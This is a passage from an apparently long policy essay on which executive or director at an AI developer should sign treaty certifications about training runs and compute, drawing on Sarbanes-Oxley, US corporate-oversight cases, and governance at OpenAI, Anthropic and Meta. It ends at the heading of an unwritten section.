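In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members.

About half a dozen people familiar with the OpenAI team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever said it never received the computing power the company had promised. They spoke anonymously to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike said publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

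Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. At the fictional developer with 100,000 chips, the first reading would give the team 20,000 chips and the second 5,000. Under the third, the team could receive 1,000 chips for three years without any breach of the promise. OpenAI closed the team before the fourth year, when the third reading would have required it to provide the bulk of the computing power.

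In practice the team depended on the same compute budget as everyone else, which OpenAI's leaders reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, but Kahn's sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Someone trying to identify who controlled the team's chips could easily have named only McGrew, because the refusals came from him.

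The sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. He had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. He was one of the team's two official leaders, but he had no access to its work for nearly six months. Most of the sources said the compute shortage grew worse in this period, while one said it had been there from the start.

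A statutory right would be stronger than this promise, because a court could enforce it and the law could define the percentage. But courts are slow compared with 69 hours. If a law entitled an officer to order a halt but let someone else refuse, the officer would be in much the same position as the Superalignment team. The law also has to give the officer a means of carrying out the halt, such as scheduler access or operators who must obey the order.

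### Responsibility that follows power

American food and drug law already bases some criminal responsibility on a person's power instead of their knowledge. Joseph Dotterweich managed a company that bought medicines from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, and the jury convicted only him. The offence required no proof that he knew anything was wrong, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4 in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

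Justice Frankfurter wrote that the offence covered everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal transaction. He reasoned that managers should bear the risk because they at least have the opportunity to find out about a danger, while the customers who take the medicine have none. He declined to list the employees who would qualify, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

The Supreme Court applied the idea to a much bigger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. After inspectors found rodent-contaminated food in the company's Baltimore warehouse, the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park. He consulted the vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was taking care of the problem. Inspectors still found contaminated food on a later visit. A jury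 convicted Park on five counts, the judge fined him $50 for each, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions six to three.

Under the Court's test, prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His title was evidence of that authority but did not prove it on its own. An executive could defend against the charge by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

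Something similar could easily happen at an AI developer. The chief executive hears about the unlisted run on day 80, the general counsel says that the head of infrastructure is handling it, and the run crosses the threshold. Under an offence modelled on *Park*, the chief executive might still be liable despite having trusted a colleague. A compliance manager who had sent warnings all week but could not cancel the job would have a good defence.

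The doctrine would not make anyone guilty of a knowingly false certification, because that offence requires knowledge. Lawmakers would have to create a separate offence, such as failing to prevent an unreported covered run, and say clearly that it required no knowledge. *Dotterweich* and *Park* concerned a food and drug law from which Congress had left out that requirement, and judges would not necessarily read the same choice into an AI law.

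The defence of powerlessness could also encourage executives to protect themselves by giving the power to stop jobs to someone more junior and avoiding involvement with the scheduler. The *Park* test partly addresses this, because an executive who can overrule the junior person still has authority. It works less well if the company spreads the power so widely that nobody clearly holds it.

The main objection is that such laws punish people who have done nothing wrong. Justice Murphy, dissenting in *Dotterweich*, argued that guilt is personal and that holding a corporate office should not by itself make someone a criminal. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Park*, accepted a negligence standard but thought the judge's instructions had let the jury convict Park without finding him negligent.

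The objection is stronger for AI than it was for the warehouse. Everyone agrees that rodents should not be in food, but whether six smaller runs count as one covered run can depend on a definition that engineers dispute. The penalties would probably also be much heavier than $50 a count. It would be fairer to require proof of negligence. Prosecutors would then have to show that an executive with the power to stop a run failed to take reasonable steps to find out about it or halt it. That standard would still cover an executive who never asked, whom the offence of knowing falsehood usually misses.

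### Titles that move

A rule that named the chief technology officer would have applied to McCandlish at Anthropic until October 2025 and to Patil afterwards. Because McCandlish kept pretraining, the rule would have stopped covering the person who led the largest training runs and started covering the person who ran the machines, with no change in its wording. At OpenAI in August 2026, a rule that named the head of data centres would have applied to a man whose job the company had already given to three others.

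Companies made these changes for other reasons, but a company could make the same changes to avoid a treaty. The law could instead describe the power, as some existing laws do, and apply to whoever can order any training job to stop and enforce that order. But such a description might fit two people, or nobody.

Lawmakers could require each developer to name who holds each of the four powers and to report every change within days, much as the American chemical weapons rules do for employees who file declarations. If no single person could stop every run, including those on rented chips, the developer would have to give someone that power before it trained anything above the threshold. It could do so partly through contracts that require its cloud companies to act on that person's order.

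The law needs a rule for when the certifying officer changes partway through a period. An officer who took over on day 75 of a 90-day period would have controlled the chips for only the last 15 days. The law could require the departing officer to sign for the first 75 days before leaving, while the company still had some hold over him or her.

The government would also need to check that the named person really had the power. Records showing who refused requests for chips would help. An inspector could test this more directly by picking an ordinary training job without warning and asking the officer to stop it. The company would lose little, since it could restart the job from the last saved copy. An officer who took three days to get it stopped would have been too late for the run on day 80.

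## The chief executive as signer

A chief executive may have no login to the job scheduler, but no other executive can cancel a chief executive's order to stop a run. Those who want the chief executive to sign cite this authority. They also argue that the chief executive can demand any information in the company and gains the most if the company breaks the agreement and gets away with it. For these reasons, they think the chief executive should bear the criminal risk of a false certificate.

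### Authority, information and gain

The soundest argument for having the chief executive sign is that they have authority over the company's computing power. OpenAI moved control of its computing power between executives several times in 2026, but such moves never remove the chief executive's authority over it. If the law made a subordinate sign instead, the person who ordered an illegal run might never have signed a certification. A chief executive is also harder to replace for refusing to sign, since normally only the board can do it.

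Some boards also supervise risk directly. At OpenAI, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company manages risk, according to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). A chief executive who can overrule every employee may still have to answer to such a committee.

The more serious weakness is that the chief executive's authority helps only if the chief executive wants to use it. A chief executive can refuse a research team that wants to continue past the threshold, but one who wants to continue will both give the order and sign the certificate.

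A chief executive has the right to ask for any information in the company, but also has to know what to ask for. Asking for "everything about training" would produce more logs than anyone could read, but a list of every large run would be manageable because the developer's chips can complete only a limited number in a given period. At 40 per cent of peak, the fictional developer's 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for at most 31 runs of 10^25 FLOP or about 310 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The chief executive could reasonably read a list of every run above 10^24 FLOP, with the name of the model each one contributed to, and ask about any that looked odd. The chief executive would still have to rely on the people and software that compiled the list to make it complete and accurate.

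Chief executives take part in the biggest decisions. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An executive who speaks publicly about such choices could hardly claim that flagship runs were too technical to follow. That claim would be more plausible for an experiment in another department that had grown too large.

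Whether the chief executive gains most from a violation depends on the company. A founder with a large shareholding might gain far more than anyone else from a secret run that put the company ahead, while a hired chief executive might gain less than the researcher credited with the result. A large gain is also a motive to lie, so the government needs independent evidence as well if the person who would profit most is the only one vouching that there was no violation.

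Even if all three claims were true, they would show only that the law should give the chief executive a strong reason to prevent violations. Making it a crime to knowingly sign a false certification also gives the chief executive a reason not to find out about violations. The United States has tried to address this problem in its law on company accounts.

### Two certifications for company accounts

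Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The Act created two certifications for companies that file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. A privately held AI developer might not file these reports, so a treaty law would have to set its own test for which companies it covers.

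The first certification comes from section 302, which, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the principal executive officer and the principal financial officer, "or persons performing similar functions", to certify every annual and quarterly report. The duty depends on the officer's job rather than the title, so a company cannot avoid it by giving its chief executive a different title. Much of what the officers affirm would also apply to AI.

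| What a financial signer affirms under section 302 | A possible equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The officer has reviewed the report | The signer has read the list of covered runs and the chip register |
| As far as the officer knows, the report contains no important falsehood or misleading omission | As far as the signer knows, all three statements are true |
| The officers have designed controls so that others in the company and its consolidated subsidiaries tell them important facts | The signer has set up channels through which every unit reports large runs |
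| The officers have evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report and stated their conclusions | The signer has checked whether an unlisted run would come to light, and has reported the result |
| The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in the controls | The signer has told outside evaluators and the board about gaps in the logs and about anyone who altered them |

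The third and fourth rows matter most here because they concern what the officer has done to find out about any fraud. An officer who knew nothing of a fraud could still truthfully affirm the statement in the second row.

The second certification, from section 906, is shorter and carries its own criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, the chief executive and chief financial officer must attach a written statement to each periodic report that contains financial statements. The statement must certify that the report fully complies with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances.

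Under the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so "willfully", the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require knowledge, so the difference between them depends on the meaning of "willfully". In American criminal law, the word usually means that the person also knew the conduct was unlawful, although courts have read it in several ways. Lawmakers who copy the two levels into an AI law should define the word. Otherwise, a trial could depend on whether a signer who knew about an unlisted run also knew that the rules covered it.

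Despite its title, the provision penalizes officers who certify falsely, not those who refuse to certify. An AI law should do the same. A chief executive who could not vouch for the completeness statement could then file an explanation instead, and the government would know where to start looking.

Under section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also repay any bonuses and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first issued the faulty accounts. They must also repay any profit from selling the company's shares in that time. Both duties apply even if the misconduct was not theirs and they did not know of it. A similar rule for AI could apply whenever a company had to correct a certificate because of misconduct, without proof of what the chief executive knew.

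Section 304 does not cover gains on shares that the executive keeps. Suppose a founder holds $10 billion of a developer's shares and an unreported run raises their value by 1 per cent. The founder gains $100 million, twenty times the highest fine under section 906, and would not have to repay any of it before selling the shares. For someone that rich, the threat of prison would have to provide most of the deterrence, and a prison sentence requires proof that the founder knew the certification was false.

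### HealthSouth and the claim of ignorance

Prosecutors tested the new Sarbanes-Oxley Act against Richard Scrushy, who founded the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth and ran it as chief executive. The company had overstated its earnings for years. Several of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy of charges that included false certification.

Scrushy argued that his subordinates had carried out the fraud and hidden it from him. His lawyers told the jury that the former finance chiefs had made deals with prosecutors and had good reason to blame him. The acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In 2009 a judge hearing a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

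One trial cannot show how often such a defence works, and chief executives in other accounting scandals have gone to prison. But HealthSouth does show that prosecutors may have to rely on witnesses a jury may not believe, because the people who know most about what the chief executive heard are often those who committed the offence.

The same could happen over an unlisted training run. The head of training, who also faces prison and has agreed to cooperate with prosecutors, testifies that the chief executive approved the run in a conversation. The chief executive remembers discussing a much smaller experiment. Without a written record, a jury could reasonably doubt either account. An alert that the chief executive had opened, or a list of large runs with his or her questions in the margin, would be better evidence than an accomplice's testimony.

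### A duty to build the reporting system

One answer to a chief executive who claims ignorance is that staying informed was part of the job. Section 302 partly supports this. Its signers affirm that they are responsible for the company's controls and designed them so that others would report important information to them. If a chief executive never set up such controls, that affirmation is false, whatever he or she knew about the accounts.

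The criminal law gives this answer less support. Section 302 directs the SEC to write the rules and contains no penalty itself. The penalties in section 906 apply to an officer who knows that the financial report fails to meet the requirements. A chief executive who built poor controls but sincerely believed the accounts has not committed that offence. Prosecutors could use other laws against a chief executive who lied in a filing about having built controls, but they would have to prove the lie.

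Good controls can also fail. At HealthSouth, the finance chiefs who admitted fraud held the post that a chief executive would rely on for accurate accounts. If the head of training and the person who runs the job scheduler both lied about a run, a careful chief executive might sign a false certificate without breaching any duty, because the duty is to build a reasonable system, not to guarantee that nobody will defeat it.

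A treaty law could close much of the gap by requiring the certificate to include a statement about the reporting system and making it a crime to knowingly lie in it. The statement should concern specific acts. For example, the chief executive could affirm that in the past 90 days an independent team had started a harmless job that looked like an unlisted covered run, and had told him or her how long the company took to notice. If nobody had run the test, the chief executive could hardly claim not to know, because he or she would have received no result. Prosecutors would therefore need to prove much less about what the chief executive was told in conversations.

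The test would also be useful to an honest signer. If the company took 40 days to notice the decoy, the chief executive would have little basis for certifying that there was no other covered run. A dishonest company could warn its staff that a test was coming, so the independent team would have to keep the timing secret, even from the chief executive.

A chief executive can overrule employees but should not be able to pressure outside reviewers. Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars company officers and directors from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an outside auditor to make the accounts misleading. Only the SEC can enforce this ban in civil cases. An AI law would need similar protection for the evaluators who check compute records, especially if the developer pays them.

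### Whether the signatures informed anyone

Researchers have tried to measure whether investors learned anything from executives' certifications. Their best opportunity came just before Sarbanes-Oxley, in June 2002, when the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of recent reports. The deadline for most was 14 August. If investors had doubted a company's accounts and found the oaths reassuring, its shares should have risen when it filed, by more than movements in the wider market would explain.

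Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, found no significant market reaction to the certifications. But Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, looked only at the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose unusually when they certified. The rise was larger for banks whose business was harder for outsiders to assess.

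The results may be compatible. Outsiders have difficulty judging a bank's loans, so an executive's oath could add more there than at a manufacturer. But 42 companies is a small group, and investors who had already guessed which companies would certify had little reason to react when they did. If Hirtle is right, an AI developer looks more like a bank than a manufacturer, since outsiders can see very little of what its chips are doing.

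Neither result is much evidence of whether certification makes people more honest, because share prices reflect what investors believe, and a false oath can reassure them. An AI certificate would also go to a government, perhaps in secret, so there might be no market reaction to measure. It would be better to compare certificates with independent evidence, such as the number of unlisted runs that inspectors found at companies where the chief executive signed and at companies where someone else did.

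### What the executives signed at the White House

President Trump and six AI company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety document, on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The executives included the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company instead of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

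Brockman oversaw OpenAI's products and core infrastructure at the time, so he may have had more direct control over its chips than Altman did, though no published account suggests that OpenAI chose him for that reason. Still, lawmakers who want the chief executive's signature would have to require it explicitly, because one of the six companies sent someone else even to a White House ceremony.

The accord describes four layers of checks. A company's internal controls should monitor its models' abilities, behaviour and risks, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team should verify that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

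The accord looks much like the system around company accounts, but it lacks an important requirement that an executive regularly certify that the controls exist and work. The signatures of 29 September are promises about future conduct, whereas a treaty certification is a statement about what has already happened. If a signer never hires an auditor, the company has broken a promise, but the signer has not made a false statement to the government about a training run.

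The voluntary AI safety pact signed by Trump and AI CEOs has no stated consequence for breaking it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The pact creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

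The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If that happened, a chief executive could certify that the four layers were working, much as section 302 requires for financial controls. A treaty law would have to add the compute records, because the accord covers what models can do and whether they behave as intended. A company could meet all four layers without counting the FLOP in a training run or keeping a register of its chips.

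### Which chief executive signs for a group

The signatures also show that "the chief executive" can be ambiguous when a developer belongs to a larger company. Google DeepMind develops Google's most advanced models and is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Sundar Pichai signed the accord as Google's chief executive, and the head of DeepMind did not sign. It is less clear which company Musk signed for, since Mascellino lists him under xAI, while The News International names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the signatory.

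The head of a laboratory like DeepMind is likely to know far more about its training runs than the head of its parent company. But the laboratory may share chips with search, advertising and cloud services, and its head may have no power over those departments. If the laboratory trained a model and a product department then trained it further, each could use less than 10^25 FLOP while the total went over. The signer therefore has to be someone who receives compute figures from both.

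Sarbanes-Oxley places the duty to sign at the top of a corporate group. The officers of the company that files the report must sign, and they must have controls that ensure they receive important information from its consolidated subsidiaries, the companies whose accounts it combines with its own. The same rule for AI would make Alphabet's chief executive the signer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took on that post as well in 2019, so the choice between Google and Alphabet makes no practical difference while one person holds both posts. At another group, the choice could determine whether the signer had any day-to-day contact with AI.

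The accounting definition would leave some gaps. A group might supply chips to a joint venture whose accounts it does not consolidate, and later use a model the venture trained. A treaty law should therefore cover any training that the group controls or supplies with chips, whatever share of the business it owns. It should also require the head of the laboratory to give the group's chief executive a supporting certification, so that a signer with little technical knowledge can rely on a named person's account.

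The choice is harder still when a developer works in more than one country. DeepMind is based in London, while Google and Alphabet are based in California. If both countries joined the agreement, the British government might want a certificate from someone it could prosecute in Britain, and the American government would want the same at home. They could agree that the group's chief executive signs for all its training and that the head of the laboratory signs separately in Britain for the work done there. The two governments would then have to compare the training runs listed in each certificate, because a run divided between the countries could otherwise be left off both.

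A corporate group could also try to avoid certification by moving its legal home abroad. Under Section 302, a company that reincorporates outside the United States cannot use the move to weaken the certification. An equivalent rule for AI would require certification for training carried out in the country or ordered from it, so the chief executive would still have to sign after the company moved its registered office abroad.

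## The board chair as signer

Since the chief executive may order an illegal training run, the law could make the board chair sign instead. The chair would then bear the criminal risk. The chair may not depend on the chief executive for their position, but may never have seen a record of a training run.

### Oversight and management

Managing a company means deciding what it does from day to day, while overseeing it means appointing the people who manage it, questioning them and, if necessary, dismissing them. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, as the law firm Morris James notes. In practice, the board directs the executives, who manage the company.

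The law reserves few decisions for directors. William Allen, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, listed mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. At the fictional developer, the board might approve a large rental contract and the year's research budget, but it would not approve individual training jobs, including the one an engineer finds on day 80.

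The chair also has less power than the title suggests. Directors act by voting together, so a chair who is not an executive usually can't order an engineer to cancel a run. The chair can phone the chief executive and, if that fails, call a board meeting. If the run is 69 hours from the threshold, there is just enough time to do both.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Allen's list comes from his opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), the starting point for American law on what directors must try to find out. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and it pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

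Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information, including about compliance with the law. But they need not know the details of everything the company does, and only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the bad faith required for liability. He considered the claims against Caremark's board extremely weak and approved a settlement that consisted mainly of promises to supervise better.

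In February 1993, outside auditors told a committee of Caremark's board that the company's controls had no material weaknesses. A later indictment alleged payments to one doctor from 1986 through 1993. If Caremark's chair had certified in February 1993 that the company was obeying the law, he or she could have cited a reputable auditor's report, and the certificate might still have been false.

The ice cream maker Blue Bell had much less of a system. In 2013 and 2014 its managers received repeated positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. In September 2014 an executive told the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. An outbreak the following year killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled all its products.

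A shareholder sued, and a lower court dismissed the case. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The shareholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Chief Justice Strine, writing for the court, accepted these allegations as true, as judges do at that stage. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. Strine answered that this showed at most that managers were following routine rules. He reasoned that the board had to make an effort to monitor food safety because it was "mission critical" for a company that made essentially one product.

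A training treaty would be central to a company that does little except develop AI models, so its directors would probably breach their duty if they never arranged to hear about large training runs. The board of a conglomerate such as Alphabet could argue that AI training is one concern among many, but that argument weakens as AI takes up more of the business.

Vice Chancellor Laster ruled in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about sexual harassment at the company, that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. They must set up reporting within their own areas and either deal with signs of wrongdoing there or report them upwards. They also can't ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department. A head of training at an AI developer who learned of an unlisted run would therefore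 have to act on it or report it, and so might a finance chief who came across it by accident.

Officers are liable only if they act in bad faith, which is hard to prove. The law firm Akerman expects it to be especially hard when the wrongdoing lies outside the officer's area. In the McDonald's suit, Laster let the claim against the company's former head of human resources go ahead in January 2023, but the court dismissed the case against both officers and directors on 1 March, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

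Directors and officers owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, who enforce them through civil suits, usually after something has gone badly wrong. A shareholder who profits from an illegal run has little reason to sue. If a government wants directors to examine records of computing work, the treaty law has to require it.

### What an independent chair could add

The best reason to involve the chair is independence. A compute officer who refuses to sign can be fired the same day, while only the directors or shareholders can remove an outside chair. The chair can also hear from staff and outside evaluators without the chief executive present, and a board committee can protect a compliance officer whom the chief executive wants to fire.

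A board can also commission its own inquiry by hiring a law firm, giving it access to messages and training logs, and requiring executives to cooperate. Such an inquiry could settle whether the chief executive approved a run in a conversation that the participants remember differently. But it would rarely finish before a certificate was due. When OpenAI's directors hired a law firm to review the dismissal of Sam Altman, the review took about three months, roughly as long as a certification period.

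Supporters might also argue that the chair's signature shows other states that the whole company stands behind the certificate, not just its current management. This could matter somewhat in China, where each company registers a legal representative, often the chair, to act in its name. But the signature adds little legally, because a law implementing the treaty binds the company whoever signs. A foreign government would also learn more about compliance from power meter readings than from the chair's signature.

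Christiano made a similar point when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He wrote that his joining was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If a safety researcher's presence on a board is not meant to reassure outsiders, a chair's signature should not reassure them without supporting evidence.

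### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to do its job. Their complaint was that they could not rely on him for the information they needed to oversee the company, though they did not publicly accuse him of any particular lie.

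Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said that nobody told the board in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that its members learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could hardly tell how well they were working.

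OpenAI disputed the significance of this. Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting the matter. He pointed to the law firm's review, which found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and the board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

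The reply is reasonable for ChatGPT, since executives who thought they were releasing a modest demonstration might see no need to consult the directors. But an executive could make the same judgement about a training run that began as an experiment and grew past the threshold. An outside director could at least learn about ChatGPT on Twitter because it was public, but would find no sign of a training run there.

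"The board" in Toner's account can't have meant every director, because Altman was one himself, and so was the chair, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. If a law had required the chair's signature in 2023, Brockman would have signed. He knew far more about the company's model training than outside directors such as Toner did, but he lacked their independence because, as an executive, he worked under Altman.

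The other directors removed Brockman as chair on the same day they dismissed Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another outside director who had voted against him, lost their seats. The board acted within hours, which would be fast enough to stop the run on day 80, but it could not make its decision last. A chair who refused to certify a popular chief executive's training run might face the same pressure. However, the public knew little about why Altman was dismissed, and employees might be less willing to defend a chief executive whose company had broken a criminal law.

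### Who the chair is at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Mark Zuckerberg is both chair and chief executive of Meta and holds shares that carry a majority of the votes. If a law required the chair and the chief executive to sign, he would provide both signatures. Blue Bell also combined the posts from 2014, when its chief executive, Paul Kruse, succeeded his father as chair. Its directors later voted on whether to separate them, and one who owed his career to the Kruse family voted against Kruse. Strine still doubted that this director could decide impartially whether the company should sue Kruse. A director may be independent enough for an ordinary vote but not for one that could ruin a friend, and refusing to support a certificate could well have that effect.

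Anthropic's chief executive and board chair are different people, but they are siblings and both are executives. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair. She presumably knows much more about the company than an outside chair would, but a government that wanted a check on the chief executive would have to choose another director to sign.

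It might look to the directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic. In 2023 the Trust could elect one of five directors, and its share was due to grow in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

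A single vacancy can remove that majority. In early October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). This left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had wanted an inquiry into a training run and the other three had opposed it, Amodei could have decided the matter.

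Published accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Both may be right about different decisions, but loops notes that the agreement governing the Trust is not public. Under the share sale plan, the founders would receive a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose.

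The trustees would make poor signers. The newest, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026) and could no doubt follow a calculation in FLOP, but trustees are one step further than directors from the job scheduler. A director elected by the Trust would be a better choice. The Trust can generally remove such directors as well as elect them, so the chief executive could not easily replace one who refused to sign.

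OpenAI, by contrast, has separate boards for its nonprofit and its business, and in July 2026 it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has the final say on releasing new models, according to a repost on the Chinese site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

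The committee's power over releases comes too late for a treaty that limits training. By the time the committee considers a model, the training run is over, and the company can use the model internally even if the committee refuses to release it. The committee could support a certificate much better if it received a list of large runs before they began. It could then ask why the run that produced a model under review was not on the list.

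### What directors already sign

American directors already sign reports for the government. A listed company's annual report to the SEC, the Form 10-K, needs the signatures of its main executives and at least a majority of its directors. The directors sign on behalf of the company and make no separate certification like the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires of the chief executive and finance chief. A director can use a power of attorney to have someone else sign the report, but the SEC forbids this for the executives' certifications. Once Anthropic is listed, its directors will have to sign a 10-K every year.

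Bank directors affirm more. Every quarter, American banks report their loans, deposits, income and other figures to federal regulators in a call report. At a national bank, one officer declares that the report is correct, and at least three directors other than that officer attest that they have examined it and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it is true and correct.

The bank report that directors sign is the closest existing model for a director's signature on an AI certificate, since it is quarterly, goes to a regulator and concerns facts that the directors did not gather themselves. Several directors share the task, so a chief executive can't as easily rely on one loyal friend. But a bank has ledgers that should balance, and examiners who regularly inspect them. A director who reads an AI developer's list of covered runs can't tell from the list alone whether a run is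 missing.

### Three roles for the chair

A treaty law could give the chair one of three roles, each with a different criminal risk.

| The chair's role | What the chair affirms | What prosecutors would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the facts | The run, chip and completeness statements are true | The chair knew that at least one was false |
| Signs for the review | The board examined the certificate and specified records before the company filed it | The chair knew that the board had not done so |
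| Receives the certificate | Nothing | The chair has made no statement to prosecute |

If the chair certifies the facts, the certificate has the most senior independent signatory, but an outside chair will rarely know enough to be guilty of knowingly certifying something false. A cautious chair could demand weekly reports from the job scheduler and question team leads, but that is the executives' work, and a director who helps run the company loses some of the independence needed to judge its executives.

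Receiving the certificate without signing it would take the board almost no effort, and directors who had received a warning about unexplained chip-hours could not later claim that nobody had told them. But a board that receives the certificate after filing can't correct it, and directors may not read it among their other meeting papers.

A certification of the board's review fits the chair's position best. The chair attends the meetings and knows firsthand which records the directors saw, whom they questioned and whether anyone objected. Minutes and emails would show whether the certification was true. The chair would not be vouching for the training runs, so someone who knows them better would still have to certify the facts about them.

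The certification's wording would have to be specific. Blue Bell's chair could truthfully have certified in September 2014 that the board had discussed sanitation, because an executive had just told the directors about a good audit. He could not have certified that they had seen the listeria results. An AI law should therefore list the records that directors must see, such as the large runs, unexplained chip-hours, the results of any decoy-run test, and the outside evaluators' findings. The directors should also question the evaluators without executives present.

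The directors would need time to examine the records. If the certificate were due on the last day of the period, they could not examine the records of the final days. A deadline two weeks later would give the company time to close its records and the board time to meet. Anyone who found a run approaching the threshold would still have to report it at once.

Where the chair is an executive, a different director should sign for the review. At Anthropic this could be a director elected by the Trust, and at Meta an independent director chosen by the other independent directors. Meta's signer would still be less secure than Anthropic's, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director. The law could at least require the company to tell the government when a signing director leaves, and let the director explain the departure to officials in private.

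## The compute or infrastructure officer as signer

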